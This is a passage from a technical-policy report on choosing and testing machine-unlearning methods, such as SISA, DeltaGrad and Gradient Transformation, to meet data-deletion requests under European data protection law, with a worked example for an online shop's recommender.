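The company should fix the thresholds before it sees any results, because a small change in a threshold can greatly change them. DaRE is an exact method for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Mercuri and colleagues report that it deleted a single record 366 times faster than retraining, averaged across datasets, when its settings allowed the forest's error to rise by up to 0.1 per cent. When the settings allowed a rise of up to 1 per cent, it was 1,272 times faster.

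### Recording the evidence

Every entry should show whether the property is merely stated, proved under named assumptions or measured on named models. If none of these applies, the entry should be "untested" rather than a cross, because a cross would suggest that somebody had tried the method and it failed.

One table by Mercuri and colleagues comes close to this. For Descent-to-Delete, it lists the certificate and the assumptions about the loss from which it follows, and they note in the text that the original paper has no experiments. For DeltaGrad, the certificate entry is "N/A" because the original paper didn't measure one.

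An entry for speed needs the number of deletions beside it. In another table from Mercuri and colleagues, SISA has two rows. One gives speed-ups of 1.36 to 4.63 times, from Bourtoule and colleagues, who deleted between 8 and 39 records at a time. The other gives speed-ups of 14 to 75 times, from a later paper in which only one record was deleted. Mercuri and colleagues warn against using either table to compare methods, because the experiments behind the rows differ so much.

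Expert reports can contain wrong entries. *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (Shrishak, 2025) lists DeltaGrad under exact unlearning, but DeltaGrad estimates many of its gradients, and Mercuri and colleagues class it as approximate. A company that copied the entry might wrongly believe that DeltaGrad guarantees exact unlearning.

This is how a row for Gradient Transformation could look, turned on its side to fit the page:

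| Question | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | DyGFormer, GraphMixer and CAWN, all for dynamic graphs | Measured |
| Any guarantee? | None | No proof |
| Works on a finished model? | Yes | Measured |
| What does it need at deletion? | Gradients, the forget set, the retained set and validation data | Stated; clear from the design |
| Adds parts to the model? | No | Stated; clear from the design |
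| Deletes dated events? | Yes, if the event is a new connection | Measured on six datasets |
| Handles repeated requests? | Yes, when later requests resemble the first | Measured on one dataset |
| Handles new records between deletions? | Unknown | Untested |

In a crowded table, the row could be shortened to "tested on three dynamic-graph models; no guarantee; needs the retained set". This takes more room than three full circles, but a company that has discarded its training data can see at once that the method won't work for it.

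### Comparing the methods that remain

Mercuri and colleagues propose a trial on the company's own data. The company draws records to delete in a pattern that resembles real requests, runs each remaining method at several settings, and picks the fastest one that stays within every threshold. The trial must meet the usual conditions for a fair test, such as using the same starting model and forget set for every method. To save time, the company can run it on a random sample of the training data. Mercuri and colleagues recommend the trial only to those who expect many deletion requests, because it takes a lot of computation.

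Average accuracy can hide harm to particular groups, so Shrishak advises checking each group separately after unlearning. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives a fictional example in *TechSonar 2025* (2024), in which a school district withdraws its recordings from a language-learning tool and the tool starts marking pupils with similar accents as wrong. Retraining without the recordings could do the same damage, so comparing the unlearned model only with a retrained one might miss the problem. The company should also compare it with the original model.

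After the trial, the company no longer has a fresh retrained model to compare with each update. Mercuri and colleagues suggest estimating the gap in accuracy as

e × |current test accuracy − test accuracy of the last retrained model|,

where the company works out the multiplier e at each full retraining by measuring the real gap. Suppose the last retrained model scored 90 per cent, the current one scores 89.4 and e is 1.5. The estimated gap is 0.9 points, just inside a threshold of one point. If accuracy falls much further, it is time to retrain.

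They use a similar formula to estimate how much influence the deleted data still has, but it is much less convincing for this purpose. An update that did nothing would leave test accuracy unchanged, so the estimate could stay near zero with every deleted record still in the model. A better check is to add some fictitious customers with odd purchases at the next full training and include a few of them in each deletion batch. If the model still predicts the deleted customers' purchases better than those of fictitious customers it never saw, the method isn't removing enough of their influence.

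### What regulators and expert bodies have said

European regulators have said much more about the duty to delete data than about how to judge an unlearning method. In 2025, thirty-two data protection authorities examined how organisations handle deletion requests and received replies from 764 organisations. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates these authorities, published the results in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). The report identifies seven recurring problems, none of which concerns trained models.

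Two of the problems still matter for a comparison table. The first is personal data left in back-ups, which concerned half of the authorities. The EDPB recommends that organisations verify deletion and be able to demonstrate it. The old weights that SISA and Rewind-to-Delete rely on are arguably back-ups of what a model learned from deleted records, so a table should list what each method stores. The second is weak anonymisation. Some organisations had only masked part of the data, which doesn't count as deletion. This matters for EUPG because its legal case depends on the protected records being truly anonymous.

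France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has addressed models more directly. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* calls for "realistic and proportionate solutions" and accepts that complexity and cost can be taken into account. *AI and GDPR*, which announces the CNIL's recommendations, says these difficulties may sometimes justify refusing a request, and that the CNIL may allow flexible timelines for requests that must be met. According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, developers can retrain periodically to handle several requests at once, and must filter the model's outputs if retraining would be disproportionate.

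Legal scholars disagree about whether cost is an excuse for not fully retraining a model. Grasshoff and colleagues contrast the CNIL's position with that of Juliussen and colleagues, who argue that people have a legal right to demand full retraining because no other method has a proven guarantee. That claim about guarantees is overstated, since SISA and some certified methods also have proofs. But given the disagreement, a company can't assume that an approximate method will satisfy the law, and Grasshoff and colleagues find no standard way to verify such a method.

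The expert bodies are cautious about testing. Shrishak, in a report that the EDPB commissioned but doesn't necessarily endorse, calls membership inference an unreliable test of unlearning. A well-built model may resist the attack before anyone deletes any data, so a failed attack afterwards proves little. The EDPS considers standardised comparisons necessary because different methods suit different situations, and says that retraining is the only option if an unlearned model fails verification. At the roundtable that Gray and Smith describe, one expert stressed that experiments can show only how likely a system is to behave as intended, which is another reason not to reduce the results to a tick in the table. The group agreed that developers weren't yet routinely using exact or approximate unlearning on generative models, and that most relied on filters.

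*Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) covers uses of unlearning beyond deletion requests. It lists ways unlearning might help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, and identifies the legal ambiguities and technical gaps that hinder each one. A company using unlearning for one of these purposes would need different conditions in its table.

### A recommender already in service

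Suppose an online shop recommends products with a network like GraphMixer, trained on dated purchases, and plans to switch to a transformer like DyGFormer in six months. About 300 customers a week ask the shop to delete their data, and it handles each week's requests in one batch. Retraining takes two days and testing takes one. The shop still has its training data but saved only the final weights. The figures are invented.

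It considers six methods, including RecEraser, a sharding method for recommenders that appears in the table by Zhang and colleagues.

| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| Works on the finished model | RecEraser drops out because it has to split the data before training |
| Deletes dated purchases | GIF and GNNDelete drop out because their designs assume a static graph |
| Works on both networks | Plain fine-tuning drops out because of its results on DyGFormer |
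| Handles 26 weekly batches | Gradient Transformation and noisy fine-tuning remain, but untested |

Fine-tuning would have passed if the shop had looked only at its current network.

Two methods remain. There is little evidence that Gradient Transformation can handle repeated requests, as its row above shows. Noisy fine-tuning's guarantee covers both networks, but nobody has measured its accuracy on either, and it has badly damaged other networks of a million weights or more.

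A trial could fill these gaps. The shop would take a tenth of its customers with their complete purchase histories, since a random tenth of the purchases would leave everyone's history incomplete. It would keep both networks at full size, because noise harms larger networks more. In each of five runs per network, it would delete eight weekly batches one after another and compare the result with a retrained model after the first, fourth and eighth deletions.

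Each run requires four models trained on a tenth of the data, so the ten runs take about as much computation as four full retrainings. If each Gradient Transformation update is seven times faster than retraining, as in one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the updates add roughly one more full retraining. The shop can test noisy fine-tuning on the same models and stop early if accuracy collapses.

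Before starting, the shop should check whether the trial is worth the trouble. This table shows the computation each plan would take in its first year, measured in full retrainings:

| Plan | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain every week | 52 | 52 |
| Retrain every three weeks | 52 ÷ 3 | 17 |
| Unlearn every week, with a full retraining each quarter | 7 for updates + 4 for retraining + 5 for the trial | 16 |

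If the shop retrains every three weeks, a customer who asks for deletion just after a run begins waits 24 days, 21 for the next run to start and three for training and testing. This is within the one-month deadline that the EDPB describes, but the law also requires deletion "without undue delay", and the shop should take legal advice on that. Retraining on this schedule takes about as much computation as unlearning and leaves no untested entries, so it is the better plan. If the shop has promised customers deletion within ten days, it has to act every week. Unlearning then takes less than a third of the computation of retraining, so the trial is worth running.

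The planned switch also makes RecEraser possible again, but with 300 deletions in each batch, 20 shards would save almost no retraining. A nearest-neighbour recommender, which bases its suggestions on similar customers or products, might help more. Shrishak notes that such systems are well suited to exact unlearning, so the shop should test one before committing to a transformer.

### When retraining is the better choice

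A company with one set of machines can't start a new training run until the previous one ends. Someone whose request arrives just after a run starts has to wait for that run to finish and then for another. If training takes T days, the longest wait is at least 2T days, plus time for testing. With a one-month deadline, retraining can keep up with any number of requests if T is a little under two weeks or less.

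Retraining also makes sense when requests are rare. About 70 per cent of the organisations in the EDPB's survey received fewer than ten deletion requests a year. At that rate, carefully testing an unlearning method could take more computation than retraining. Retraining makes sense too for a model that the company will soon replace, because the company can train the new one without the deleted records.

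Gray and Smith report that developers of large language models may update an old base model instead of training a new one, so there may be no scheduled retraining to wait for. Deleting a large amount of data at once may also damage the model's other abilities. Participants at the roundtable suggested training the base model on data that is unlikely to need removal, then saving a copy before adding the rest. If a deletion request concerns the later data, the developer can return to the saved copy and repeat only the last part of training.
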